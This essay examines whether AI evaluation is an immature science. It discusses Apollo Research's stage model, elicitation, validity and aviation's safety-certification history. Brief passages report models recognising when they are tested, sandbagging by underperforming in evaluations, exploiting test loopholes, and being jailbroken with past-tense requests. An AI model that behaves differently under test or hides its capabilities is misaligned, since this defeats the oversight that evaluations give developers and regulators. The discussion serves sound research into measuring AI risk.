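# Stage models of maturity for AI evaluation, and the established fields they are modeled on

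## What AI evaluations are used for, and why people call the field immature

An AI evaluation, or eval, is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations while they train a model and before they release it, and governments and independent testers run their own. Since 2019, several groups of researchers have argued that this testing is an immature science and should develop the way aviation, medicine or metrology (the science of measurement) did. Some describe that development as a series of stages.

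People use the terms of AI evaluation loosely, but Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, gave usable definitions in its 2025 request for proposals. A task is one problem for a model to solve. A benchmark is a standardized set of tasks for repeated use. An evaluation is the whole process around the tasks, including the test conditions, grading and reporting. Two teams can therefore run the same benchmark on the same model and get different results.

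### What the results decide

Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe two uses of evaluations at the company in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*. The people training a model use development evaluations to check how the latest version is doing in areas such as hate speech or child safety. Assurance evaluations inform the decision whether to release the model. The assurance evaluations use prompts that the development team has not seen, partly because test questions leak into training data and partly because a team working towards a known test may raise the score without improving what the test is meant to measure.

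Evaluations have also taken on more consequential uses outside the companies. Open Philanthropy points to "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises some action, such as pausing training or improving security, if a model reaches a stated level of capability. How well such a promise works depends on the test that triggers it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

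### Ability and tendency

A capability test measures whether a system can do something, while a test of tendencies, which many researchers call "propensities", measures what the system does when it has several options. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI testing institute (UK AISI), describes a common capability test called the capture-the-flag challenge, in which an AI agent has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Finding the flag is evidence of the agent's hacking skill, but not of whether it would break into a computer during an ordinary office job. To find that out, testers would have to give the agent many ordinary office tasks in which a break-in is possible, and count how often it breaks in.

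*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a system's ability to complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the setting allows harm to follow. Ability and tendency also require different evidence. One success is enough to show ability, barring luck or a leaked answer, but a tendency is a rate, and a measured rate means little unless the test situations resemble the real ones.

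Models can distort the results of both kinds of test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when tested, measurements of its tendencies are unreliable. In experiments, models have also performed worse in evaluations than in other contexts, a pattern known as sandbagging, which makes measurements of ability unreliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves open how reliably future systems could recognize a well-designed evaluation.

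### Why a failed test proves little

Much of the worry about immaturity concerns dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a system could help cause serious harm, such as through a cyberattack or weapons development. The hoped-for result is that the system fails, but failures are hard to interpret because they depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or training that testers use to bring out a system's best performance.

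In an invented example, a tester asks a model how many bolts a depot holds if it starts with 23 boxes of 17 bolts each, sends out 158 bolts, and then receives 4 more boxes. The tester tells the model to reply with only a number, and it answers 291, which is wrong. The tester then changes one line of the prompt to ask for the working before the answer, and the same model writes 391, then 233, then 301, which is right. Language models build a reply piece by piece, so the intermediate sums become part of the text from which the model continues.

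A tester who stopped after the first prompt would have recorded that the model cannot do the sum. That error is harmless when the sum is about bolts, but if the task were a step in making a pathogen, the tester would have cleared a model that can do it.

*We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024), a post by the AI safety testing organization Apollo Research, cites a finding by Sclar and colleagues (2023) that subtle changes in prompt format moved the scores of some open-source models by as much as 76 accuracy points. Anthropic reported a smaller swing, about 5 percentage points, from changes as trivial as labeling the answer options (1) instead of (A). Prompting could also reverse a ranking. In late 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra took the top score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with a new way of sampling and combining answers. When the testers instead drew 32 answers from each model and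 took the majority vote, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher. Days later, a Microsoft prompting method called Medprompt produced a new record, barely above Gemini Ultra's.

These models are old now, and the figures are scores over whole benchmarks rather than results on a single task. Current models may well be less sensitive to brackets, but the logical difficulty doesn't depend on how much the scores change. To call a model safe because it failed, a tester needs an upper bound on capability, which is a claim that the system cannot do more than a stated amount however anyone prompts or equips it. UK AISI staff try to establish that bound by rewriting prompts, adjusting the settings that control how varied the model's output is, training the model further on similar tasks, getting around its safeguards, and building software around it that supplies tools and handles errors. They still say they have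 "a long way to go" before they could claim to be near what a well-motivated actor would get out of the same system. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation applies only to one testing configuration.

Elicitation can also lead testers to overstate what a model can do if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score. UK AISI therefore keeps separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

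A model's failure on a capability test can still be informative. Open Philanthropy cites Luca Righetti, who argued that the capability tests of the time gave reassurance when a model failed but left everyone unsure when it passed. This is consistent with the complaint that failures show little, because how much a failure shows depends on the difficulty of the task. If a model with decent elicitation fails a task far easier than the harmful act, a better prompt would have to close a very large gap, so the failure is some evidence that the model can't carry out the act. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and testers lose that reassurance. They then need harder tasks, on which the meaning of a failure again depends on how hard they tried to get the model to succeed.

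### Validity, reliability and coverage

Even with perfect elicitation, a test can fail to provide the information people want. Most of the terms used for this problem in the literature come from the social sciences.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. On a multiple-choice exam meant to measure reasoning, models may score points through shortcuts, a fault that Bengio and colleagues find in many benchmarks. In a subtler case, Open Philanthropy notes that Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, measures a precursor of catastrophic cyber ability but does not directly test whether a model can discover the rare, valuable software flaws that elite attackers use. A high score on Cybench is therefore much stronger evidence of hacking skill than of catastrophic ability.

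External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Bengio and colleagues describe a striking failure. Researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. On standard benchmarks they scored about as well as their more reliable counterparts. Anyone looking only at the benchmarks would have seen no difference. (Some authors blur the two kinds of validity. Open Philanthropy defines construct validity by how well scores track real-world performance, which takes in a good deal of external validity.)

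A test is reliable if testers get the same result when they run it again. They can check this for automated benchmarks. Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, is harder to repeat because the result depends on who is on the team and what instructions they have. UK AISI says that in its own expert red-teaming, it usually runs each scenario once.

Coverage is the share of a system's possible situations that an evaluation samples. For a general-purpose model, that share is bound to be tiny because users can type anything. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense, which a test suite written entirely in the present tense would have missed. UK AISI found a different coverage problem in cybersecurity, where performance varied so much between areas that a low score in one was a poor guide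 to the rest.

A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. A virology quiz might give the same score every time without measuring whether the model can talk a novice through a laboratory procedure.

### Who calls the field immature

Weidinger and colleagues, describing their own employer's methods, wrote in 2024 that safety evaluation was "still at an early point" and had a lot to learn from healthcare, aviation and the car industry. The gaps they listed included tests that covered only text, and tests that examined a model in isolation when the harm depends on the person using it. For example, a benchmark cannot show whether a user believes false information from a chatbot.

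In 2025, Open Philanthropy was "worried that the current evaluations paradigm isn't mature enough" for the role that governments and companies had given it. It offered grants of roughly $0.2 million to $5 million for harder benchmarks, research on how capabilities grow and relate to each other, and better access for outside testers. UK AISI had already judged the science "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

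In the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the most recent of the large reviews, Bengio and colleagues call research on metrics "immature and fragmented". They contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds. Nobody can yet give that kind of assurance for an AI system. The 2025 edition had also called the methods immature. Since then, reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

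Many organizations therefore agree that the field is immature, but their views are less independent than they look. Open Philanthropy quoted the 2025 edition of the Safety Report and listed Apollo Research's post among useful earlier work. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, commented on drafts of Open Philanthropy's text and informally reviewed the 2026 report. Several of these organizations also fund or carry out evaluation research, and people who call their own field immature are usually seeking money for it. These ties and interests don't make the diagnosis wrong. The admission from Google DeepMind's staff probably deserves the most weight, since a developer has some reason to present its tests as adequate.

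It is also debatable how young the field is. *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) applauds Apollo Research's call for a science of evals and adds comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". Apollo Research acknowledges that fairness and bias researchers have run evaluations for years and developed voluntary standards, and that benchmarks have been part of machine learning since its early days. Its complaint is mainly about evaluations of dangerous capabilities in language models.

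### What a stage model claims

Calling a field immature suggests that it could mature, and a stage model describes how. Apollo Research's model has three stages, nascent, maturing and mature, and uses aviation as the example. Any such model combines three claims that need separate evidence.

One claim behind stage models is that fields pass through the same phases in the same order. Apollo Research says this of "most scientific and engineering fields", but historical evidence could show it to be false. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post *We need a science of evals* raised the possibility of a "Kuhnian scenario", after Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described science as long settled periods broken by upheavals. In that scenario, a field may look mature, turn out to be missing something basic, and need a breakthrough that moves it into a new paradigm. AI evaluation is also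 harder because the systems it studies keep changing. Weidinger and colleagues say that benchmarks have a limited shelf life. The field may therefore have to repeat work that seemed finished.

Stage models also rely on the claim that observers can recognize a phase by its markers, such as agreed standards or stated uncertainty. This claim could be wrong even if the phases are in the right order, because a field could have the markers without being mature. For example, physicists sometimes require a result to be at least five standard deviations from what they would expect by chance, and Apollo Research describes this as a practice to learn from. But an evaluator could meet that threshold with a test that has poor construct validity, and would then be extremely confident about the wrong quantity. A committee could also agree on a standard for a bad test.

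The most practically important claim is that a young field can develop faster by copying an older one. This claim does not depend on the other two. Error bars help an evaluator whether or not sciences move through phases. Even if the phases are real, copying might not help, because each field might have to learn from its own failures at its own pace. Weidinger and colleagues lean somewhat toward that view when they write that safety standards take many years and evolve together with the uses of a technology. Copying also requires choosing the right field to copy. Apollo Research points out that manufacturers test shoes for material fatigue by bending them over and over. That works because a shoe bends in much the same way in the laboratory as on the street. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) does not use engineering as its model and looks instead to the cognitive sciences, which have a long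 tradition of assessing intelligence across species.

Five proposals for modeling AI evaluation on an established field stand out, though not all of them describe stages:

- **2019:** a proposal to treat AI benchmarks as measuring instruments.
- **January 2024:** Apollo Research's stage model, with aviation as its example.
- **July 2024:** *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, a call for a discipline of "model metrology".
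- **March 2025:** three lessons from the testing of cars, aircraft and drugs, by Weidinger, Raji and colleagues.
- **June 2025:** a proposal to test AI systems on the pattern of clinical trials.

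## Apollo Research's three stages, from nascent to mature

Apollo Research published *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* on 22 January 2024, describing it as a call for action and coordination rather than a solution. A test result that blocks a release can cost a developer a great deal of money, and the developer may fight the decision in court. Apollo thought that the evaluations of the time would not survive that scrutiny.

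### The three stages

According to Apollo Research, researchers in a young field explore procedures, then turn the best of them into rigorous standards that industry and lawmakers can build on.

| | Nascent | Maturing | Mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Mostly researchers | Academics, policymakers, AI companies, auditors, civil society | The same groups, with regulators enforcing rules |
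| What they agree on | Few practices or none; they are still defining basic terms | Informal norms and best practices | Formal standards, established techniques, statistical confidence estimates |
| What the results can support | Further research | Voluntary norms, but not comprehensive laws | Laws that attach a consequence to each result |

Apollo Research lists participants only for the maturing stage. The other two entries in the participants row, and "further research", are inferences from its descriptions of a nascent field as mostly a scientific endeavor and of mature aviation as an industry with enforced rules. Apollo Research matches the nascent stage to aviation in the early twentieth century, the maturing stage to aviation from about 1920 to 1950, and the mature stage to aviation after about 1960.

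The border between maturing and mature is fairly easy to find, because a formal standard either exists or doesn't. The end of the nascent stage is harder to identify, because the post doesn't specify how many people have to agree informally, or on how much. Apollo Research also says that different parts of AI evaluation are at different stages. A stage therefore describes a kind of test better than it describes the whole field.

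### What "ready for law" requires

Apollo Research calls a mature field "ready for law" when people widely agree on the evaluation techniques and everyone knows in advance what follows from any result.

Suppose a law says that a developer must restrict access to any model that solves more than 20 of 100 specified hacking tasks. If testing techniques are unsettled, the developer can run the tasks with a bare prompt and report 12, while an outside tester who gives the same model better tools reports 31. A court would have to decide who tested properly. If the techniques are settled but the law has no threshold, both sides would report 31 but argue about whether that is high enough to require restricting access.

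Scientists can settle only the first of these disputes. Evaluators can estimate how much harm goes with a score of 31, but someone with authority has to decide how much harm is acceptable. A field with excellent methods could still fail the test because no legislature had acted.

Legislatures can also act early. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, point out that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", to be established with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Work to identify those tools was still under way when they wrote. The act also uses "evaluation" for both measuring capabilities and identifying risks. A commenter on Apollo Research's post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, similarly argued that biologists can rarely give strict bounds, yet governments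 eventually make policy when biologists start talking about a new coronavirus. Since lawmakers don't wait for a field to be "ready for law", the phrase is best read as describing when a law would hold up under challenge.

### The six questions

According to Apollo Research, people in a mature field should be able to answer questions such as these about an evaluation:

1. What precisely does it measure, and do people agree that it is a good way to measure that?
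2. How much of the system's possible input does it cover?
3. How does the system perform under different conditions?
4. Do testers get the same results when they run it again, and how can they make that more likely?
5. Does it support a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use?
6. How accurately do results on current systems predict the behavior of future ones?

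The authors' research agenda reduces to two broader questions, whether evaluators are measuring the right quantity and how far they can trust the result.

The post's example of measuring the wrong quantity is a test for violent language that detects only the most obvious cases. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, Apollo Research explains one way to guard against this. Violent language usually carries negative sentiment, so a careless test may measure negativity instead. Apollo recommends including violent passages without negative sentiment and, more generally, collecting test items that have only the behavior of interest in common. The post also suggests having people deliberately search for edge cases that the definition of the behavior gets wrong.

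Statistics mainly help show how far a test result can be trusted. If a bad outcome has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on each use, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials. A tester who sees no bad outcome in 30,000 trials can say, with the usual 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 trials with no bad outcome, the tester can say only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

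The arithmetic holds only if the trials are a random sample of normal use, and people attacking a system don't use it normally. To make a claim about every possible use, testers need coverage, which requires many more trials. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, John Burden notes that the number of samples needed for a fixed level of coverage rises exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If each feature of a task has ten settings, three features give 1,000 combinations and ten features give 10 billion. A tester with good records of how people use the system can thus give the guarantee in question 5, but may not be able to establish an upper bound on capability.

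On predicting future systems, Apollo Research cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric. If a task has ten steps and only fully correct answers count, a model that gets each step right half the time completes about 1 task in 1,000, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 35%. Someone who tracked only the final score across successive models would see steady progress on the steps as a sudden new ability, with no warning.

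### Prompt sensitivity, then and later

The post's evidence of immaturity is now mostly out of date. The 76-point swing that Sclar and colleagues found was a maximum, and it came from open-source models given a few solved examples in the prompt. Anthropic found a swing of only about 5 points. Apollo Research also cited a report by Bsharat and colleagues (2023) that offering a model a $300,000 tip for a better solution improved its performance, and concluded that evaluation was "much more an art than a science".

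One LessWrong commenter objected that many of these problems would go away with fine-tuning, meaning further training on a moderate number of questions like those in the test. The Apollo Research author who replied was unsure, because many users can prompt a model but cannot fine-tune it, so it matters what prompting alone brings out. The author had not tried this kind of fine-tuning much and wanted a general rule for how it compares with prompting. The commenter is probably right about capability tests run by people who can retrain the model. Fine-tuning helps much less when testing a model's tendencies, because it may change the tendency being tested.

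In a 2025 literature survey, Burden and colleagues still wrote that the systems under test, often language models, can be "highly sensitive to small input variations". They did not measure the effect again, so the survey is evidence that the concern persisted, but it doesn't show whether swings of 76 points still occurred.

Apollo Research recommended to NIST that testers average results over several prompts with similar meanings but different wording. Whether an average is the right summary depends on the claim being tested. If five wordings give scores of 20%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 80%, the average of 44% is a sensible estimate of what an ordinary user would get. But a tester who wants to know whether the model could help build a weapon should report the 80%, because a determined person would find that wording too.

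Results can vary with the grader as well as the prompt. Many newer tasks have no single right answer, so a person or another model has to grade the responses. The AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports new methods for estimating how reliable such graders are, and audits that treat graders as measuring instruments. In effect, researchers are asking Apollo Research's fourth question about the grader as well as the model.

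### How much computation a behavior costs

In a short note, Apollo Research proposes quantifying safety by how much computation it takes to make a model show a behavior for the first time. Its example is 1e10 FLOP, or 10 billion elementary arithmetic operations, using the best available elicitation methods.

That figure must be a placeholder. By a common rule of thumb, a language model uses about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations on one token, which is more than the example allows.

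For a more realistic example, suppose an automated attacker makes repeated attempts on such a model, each 1,000 tokens long, so each attempt uses 2 × 10¹³ operations. Model A gives a harmful answer after 100 attempts, or 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Model B is the same size and takes 100,000 attempts, or 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. By this measure, B is a thousand times more robust, and a regulator would learn more from that comparison than from a statement that both models eventually failed.

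If somebody invents an attack that breaks B after 50 attempts, B's figure drops to 10¹⁵, below A's, even though the model hasn't changed. The number depends on the best method anyone knows, and a better method can only lower it. The person developing the idea for Apollo Research conceded this when answering a question on LessWrong. The claim would have to be that a model is robust to a stated amount of computation with a stated method, which "would not guarantee us anything" but would still allow people to compare models. That seems a fair defense of using the measure to rank models against known attacks, but the measure doesn't provide an upper bound.

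Another commenter objected that operations measure computing rather than "optimization power", the post's phrase, which might be better measured in bits. Choosing one prompt out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits of selection, and choosing one out of 100,000 takes about 16.6, whatever the size of the model. The number of operations does depend on model size, so a model ten times larger that failed after the same 100 attempts would look ten times more robust. Operations are the right measure for estimating how many people could afford the attack, and the commenter accepted them for that purpose, but they are misleading as a measure of how deeply the behavior is hidden.

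The measure also leaves out how varied the bad answers are. The same reply mentions work by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which prompting produced bad outputs less often than reinforcement learning (training by reward), but its bad outputs were more diverse.

### One science or several

A commenter found it clarifying to replace "eval" with "experiment" throughout the post, because the change showed that a science of experiments on AI systems was almost too broad to be a subject. The commenter wanted to separate tests of tendencies from tests of capability, and then to divide capability tests by who elicits the capability. One test might check whether a model secretly working against its developers could do something if it wanted to. Another might check whether people could get the model to do it with today's tools, and a third whether they could do so in a few years, once the model was openly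 available and the tools had improved.

Apollo Research partly agreed, and said that defining such subcategories was necessary for progress. It defended the broad title by arguing that evaluators need some reason to be confident in a result, whatever kind of test produced it. That is true, but the six questions don't apply equally to every test. A guarantee that a behavior has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring under normal use concerns a tendency, and is little help in predicting what an expert attacker could extract from the model. Apollo Research is more careful in its comments to NIST, where it defines evaluation as the systematic measurement of a system's properties and lists capabilities, propensities and alignment separately. It describes red-teaming as a search that can show a capability exists without showing how often it appears, and benchmarking as an attempt to estimate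 how likely a behavior is over a range of inputs.

Apollo Research and one reader also disagreed about how strong a claim evaluators need to make. The reader thought Apollo mainly wanted proof that no setup exists in which a model does some harmful thing. That is very hard to prove, and the reader thought a frightening demonstration would usually be enough to make governments act. Apollo answered that it wanted better science for both kinds of claim, and that testers can't avoid the harder one by saying they aren't making it, because people will treat "we ran all the evals and didn't find anything" as evidence of safety, particularly when permission to release depends on not failing. The reply seems right to me about release decisions, where somebody has to act on a test that found nothing, but less so about alerting a government to a danger that a demonstration has already shown.

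### Building a field or making predictions

The same reader objected mainly to the post's emphasis, which could leave people thinking that the task was to find standard numbers "so we can talk to serious people". The reader thought that science aims at prediction, and that the trouble with language models is that researchers can't predict what they will do, which methods will help them or when an ability will appear.

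Apollo Research replied that if this were the main takeaway, the post would do more harm than good. It confirmed that the post was primarily about building a scientific field, which would then inform policy. Better understanding would lead to better predictions that people could use in the real world. The reader accepted most of this but still worried that researchers who set out to imitate the safety practices of engineers might neglect the scientific questions, because the standards a field can have depend on what its objects of study turn out to be like.

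That worry applies to every proposal to model AI evaluation on an older field, and the post gives it some support. Prediction comes last among the six questions and concerns only future systems. Burden gives prediction a much larger role in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. Anyone who declares a system fit for purpose is predicting how it will perform outside the test, just as a university that admits students on exam results is predicting how they will do in their courses. He therefore prefers tests that estimate an underlying ability to tests that report a score. If a program solves 80% of a set of mazes, the mazes may all have been easy. If testers instead find the largest maze it can reliably solve, they can predict something about its performance on mazes they haven't tried, and the finding shouldn't change if the mix of mazes in the test does.

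Apollo Research's later statements are mixed. In an account of its first year, it listed the argument for a science of evals under field building. But in Apollo's *an opinionated evals reading list*, Marius Hobbhahn called a paper on prediction by Ruan and colleagues (2024) the most exciting "science of evals" paper to date. Ruan and colleagues found that a small number of underlying factors accounts for models' scores across many benchmarks, and that these factors can be used to predict how larger models in the same family will score. However, the Alignment Forum copy of the list reports a check in which newly proposed methods for estimating how likely a model is to succeed at a task were not well calibrated, meaning that their estimates did not match how often the models succeeded.

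### A mature field with something missing

A commenter raised the "Kuhnian scenario", in which a mature science needs a new paradigm, but nobody replied. The model does not include such a reversal, since its stages lead only forward.

Most evaluators look only at a model's inputs and outputs. In its comments to NIST, Apollo Research says that evaluators would need stronger methods, such as ones that examine the model's internal workings, to be confident that a model *lacks* some property. If such methods arrive, the community may have to discard standards it wrote for tests of outward behavior, even ones that everybody had agreed on. Models that recognize tests could force the same change sooner. Early standards can still be useful, but this is a reason to make them easy to revise. Apollo Research recommends starting with voluntary international standards and reviewing them, perhaps every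 year.

### How new the questions are

Later work by Burden and colleagues partly supports the remark about reinventing the wheel in the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*. They sorted more than 125 papers into six "paradigms", or groups that share methods, aims and assumptions. They found that researchers in different paradigms often worked in isolation, used conflicting terms and overlooked each other's contributions. Benchmarking accounted for 57% of the papers, and "evals", meaning mainly adversarial safety tests of language models, for 10%. They chose papers partly for variety, so these are not shares of the whole literature.

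Other groups on that map work on several of Apollo Research's questions. Researchers trained in psychology design tests to infer an underlying ability from a pattern of answers, which bears directly on what an evaluation measures. Engineers working on systems such as self-driving cars look for bounds on how badly a system can behave, using methods derived from software verification. The post also asks whether evaluators are measuring the right quantity. This is the question of construct validity, an idea that goes back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. The post never uses the term, but the comments to NIST do.

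However, the older answers may not transfer to general-purpose models. Burden and colleagues say that verification requires a deep understanding of how a system works, which is often missing for these models, and that theories of human psychology may not suit them either. Apollo Research could have found most of its questions in the existing literature, but not methods ready to use on a large language model.

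### What Apollo Research told NIST

The comments to NIST, which cite the post, describe institutions more concretely and draw more on medicine than on aviation. Apollo Research asks for minimum reporting requirements like those the EQUATOR network publishes for health research. It wants somebody to check the competence of evaluators, as accreditation bodies regularly do for the organizations that approve medical devices for the European market. It also wants a government agency to collect reports of harm and near misses from AI systems, similar to how the US Food and Drug Administration monitors medicines.

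Incident reports would fill a gap in the stage model by providing an outside check. All six of its questions concern the quality of a test, so evaluators could have good answers to most of them and still miss the harms that matter. If evaluators cleared 20 models and 3 of them later caused the harm in question, investigators could find out which tests had missed it and who had run them. The method works best for harms common enough to count. For a catastrophe that must not happen even once, investigators would have to rely mostly on near misses.

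Apollo Research also held less firmly to the order of the stages in its comments to NIST. The post puts formal standards at the end of a long process, but Apollo Research told NIST that guidance was needed while the field was still nascent, because otherwise "the standard for evaluations could be set too low". As a start-up that carries out evaluations, it had a commercial interest in rules requiring independent ones. The concern is still reasonable, because companies were already releasing models on the strength of their own tests, and a weak practice can become the norm when nobody has written down a better one.

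## Whether the history of aviation supports the model

In the model, comprehensive laws come last, after formal standards and statistical confidence estimates. Apollo Research places aviation's nascent stage in the early twentieth century, its maturing stage between about 1920 and 1950, when governments and industry began to agree on basic standards, and its mature stage after about 1960, when statistical analysis began to back those standards. This is a reasonable outline of how the technology developed, but it fits the legal history less well, because governments regulated aviation by law decades before regulators quantified the probability of a failure.

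### Law before statistics

In 1919, sixteen years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, the Paris Convention on aerial navigation required aircraft on international flights to carry a certificate of airworthiness. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and had no general federal law on flying until the Air Commerce Act of May 1926. That act was already binding law, though Apollo Research cites it as an early sign of agreement on standards. The act required the secretary of commerce to rate aircraft for airworthiness, examine pilots and write air traffic rules, with a civil penalty of $500 for violations. The first certificate for an aircraft design went to a biplane, the Buhl Airster, in March 1927.

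Apollo's next landmark is the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which it dates to 1944. States signed the Chicago Convention, the treaty that provides for ICAO, in December of that year, but ICAO came into being only in April 1947, once enough of them had ratified it. Apollo adds that ICAO's standards were "not yet universally adopted". A state may still notify ICAO that its rules differ from a standard, so incomplete adoption doesn't distinguish the maturing period from the mature one.

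The date of about 1960 for statistical standards fits Britain well and the United States less well. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, recounts this history briefly in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on proving that an airplane's systems are safe. British regulators assigned probabilities to failures in the safety standard they applied to Concorde, which dates from the 1960s. American regulators adopted their basic criteria for system safety in 1970, and the FAA first attached numbers to them in 1982, 56 years after the Air Commerce Act.

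Apollo could fairly answer that the 1926 act differed from the kind of law it has in mind. Under the act, an inspector could examine a wing, or watch a pilot land, and refuse a certificate without estimating how often wings break. A law that attaches a consequence to a test score is harder to enforce until testers agree on how to obtain the score. The history therefore supports a weaker model, in which early laws cover what inspectors can already check and later ones rely more on measurement. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents fit the early stage of this model.

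The numbers came late because they depended on data from regulated flying. The British calculation started from the rate of severe accidents, about one per million flight hours. Nobody could estimate that rate until airlines had flown many millions of hours and the crashes had been recorded, so regulators could hardly have waited for the statistics before setting rules.

Accidents shaped aviation regulation more than data did. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created the agency that became the FAA. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that the agency most recently revised its system safety rules because failures in airplane systems had led to accidents and incidents, some of them partly due to weak design standards for latent failures. A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens,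 such as a backup valve sticking while the main valve still works. Until 2024, the rules allowed the FAA to certify an airplane in which a latent failure could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe.

The revision also responds to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States. After USAir Flight 427 crashed in 1994, killing 132 people, the board asked for reliably redundant rudder controls. After Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in 2000, killing 88, it asked for more attention to parts that wear out. After a battery fire on a parked Boeing 787 in 2013, it asked that applicants identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The board made the rudder recommendation in 1999, and the FAA took 25 years to write it into this rule, including 14 years after the final report of the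 working group that drafted common criteria. Apollo suggests that AI standards may need review every year, but if aviation is a guide, a mature field can be very slow to correct itself.

Aviation is also only one case. Apollo claims that most scientific and engineering fields mature in a similar way, but people choose aviation as a model largely because it became so safe. A fair test would include fields that wrote standards and then stagnated, or that never became safe.

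### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known number in aircraft certification is the permitted probability of a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA traces it to the British work on Concorde. Starting from a rate of one severe accident per million flight hours, the regulators estimated that about 10% of those accidents came from the design of the airplane's systems. They concluded that systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours.

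Checking that total was burdensome because it required analyzing every hazard and adding up the results. The regulators therefore assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 potentially catastrophic systems-related failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the one-in-10-million total, which is one in a billion.

Only the starting figure came from the accident record, and the 10% and the 100 were assumed round numbers. The FAA says it has kept the values because airplanes designed with them and the accompanying qualitative methods have been acceptably safe in service. The safety record since regulators adopted the number is therefore better evidence for it than the original calculation.

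*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) illustrates the limit with a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. A system that just meets the limit has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in that time, which amounts to about 100 million flight hours, or 3,300 hours a year for each aircraft. If an airplane really had 100 such failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about ten catastrophic failures over the same period.

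The figure belongs to a scale on which the permitted probability falls as the harm gets worse:

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Upper end of the range, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | One or more times in the life of each airplane | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Several times in the life of a number of airplanes of one type | About 1 in 100,000 |
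| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times in the life of all airplanes of one type | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Not expected in the life of all airplanes of one type | About 1 in a billion |

A failure with no effect on safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, has no probability limit.

Apollo's example of a statistical guarantee, 1 in 10,000 for "the bad outcome", doesn't specify how severe that outcome is. If one use of an AI system counted as one flight hour, 1 in 10,000 would fall in the band that the FAA allows only for minor failures. The guarantee would be acceptable if the bad outcome were a rude reply, but far too weak if it were help with a weapon. A chatbot that had 10 million conversations a day and just met the guarantee would produce about 1,000 bad outcomes daily. Someone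 has to rank the harms by severity before evaluators can copy aviation's thresholds.

### How engineers reach the number

Engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophe rather than flying an airplane for a billion hours to measure it. They identify the smaller failures that would have to coincide, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. In one of the FAA's examples, the catastrophe requires two failures. The first is latent and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present at any time. The second happens about once in a million flight hours. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour that the second failure occurs while the first is present.

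Engineers can test for a failure rate of one in a million per hour. Running a thousand copies of a component for a little over four months without a failure would be enough to show it with 95% confidence. Multiplying two modest failure probabilities gives a very small one.

It works only if the failures are independent, but a single fire might destroy both the main system and its backup. The FAA therefore asks for separate studies of common causes, including whether systems installed close together could damage each other. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. *System Design and Analysis* (1988), an earlier version of the FAA's guidance, says that even extensive service experience without such a failure "can never be enough".

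Federal regulations require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" but do not give a number. The figure of one in a billion appears in guidance that has no force of law. An applicant who meets it may still not satisfy the regulations, for example if experience indicates that the failure can happen. According to the FAA, the numbers complement but do not replace engineering judgment.

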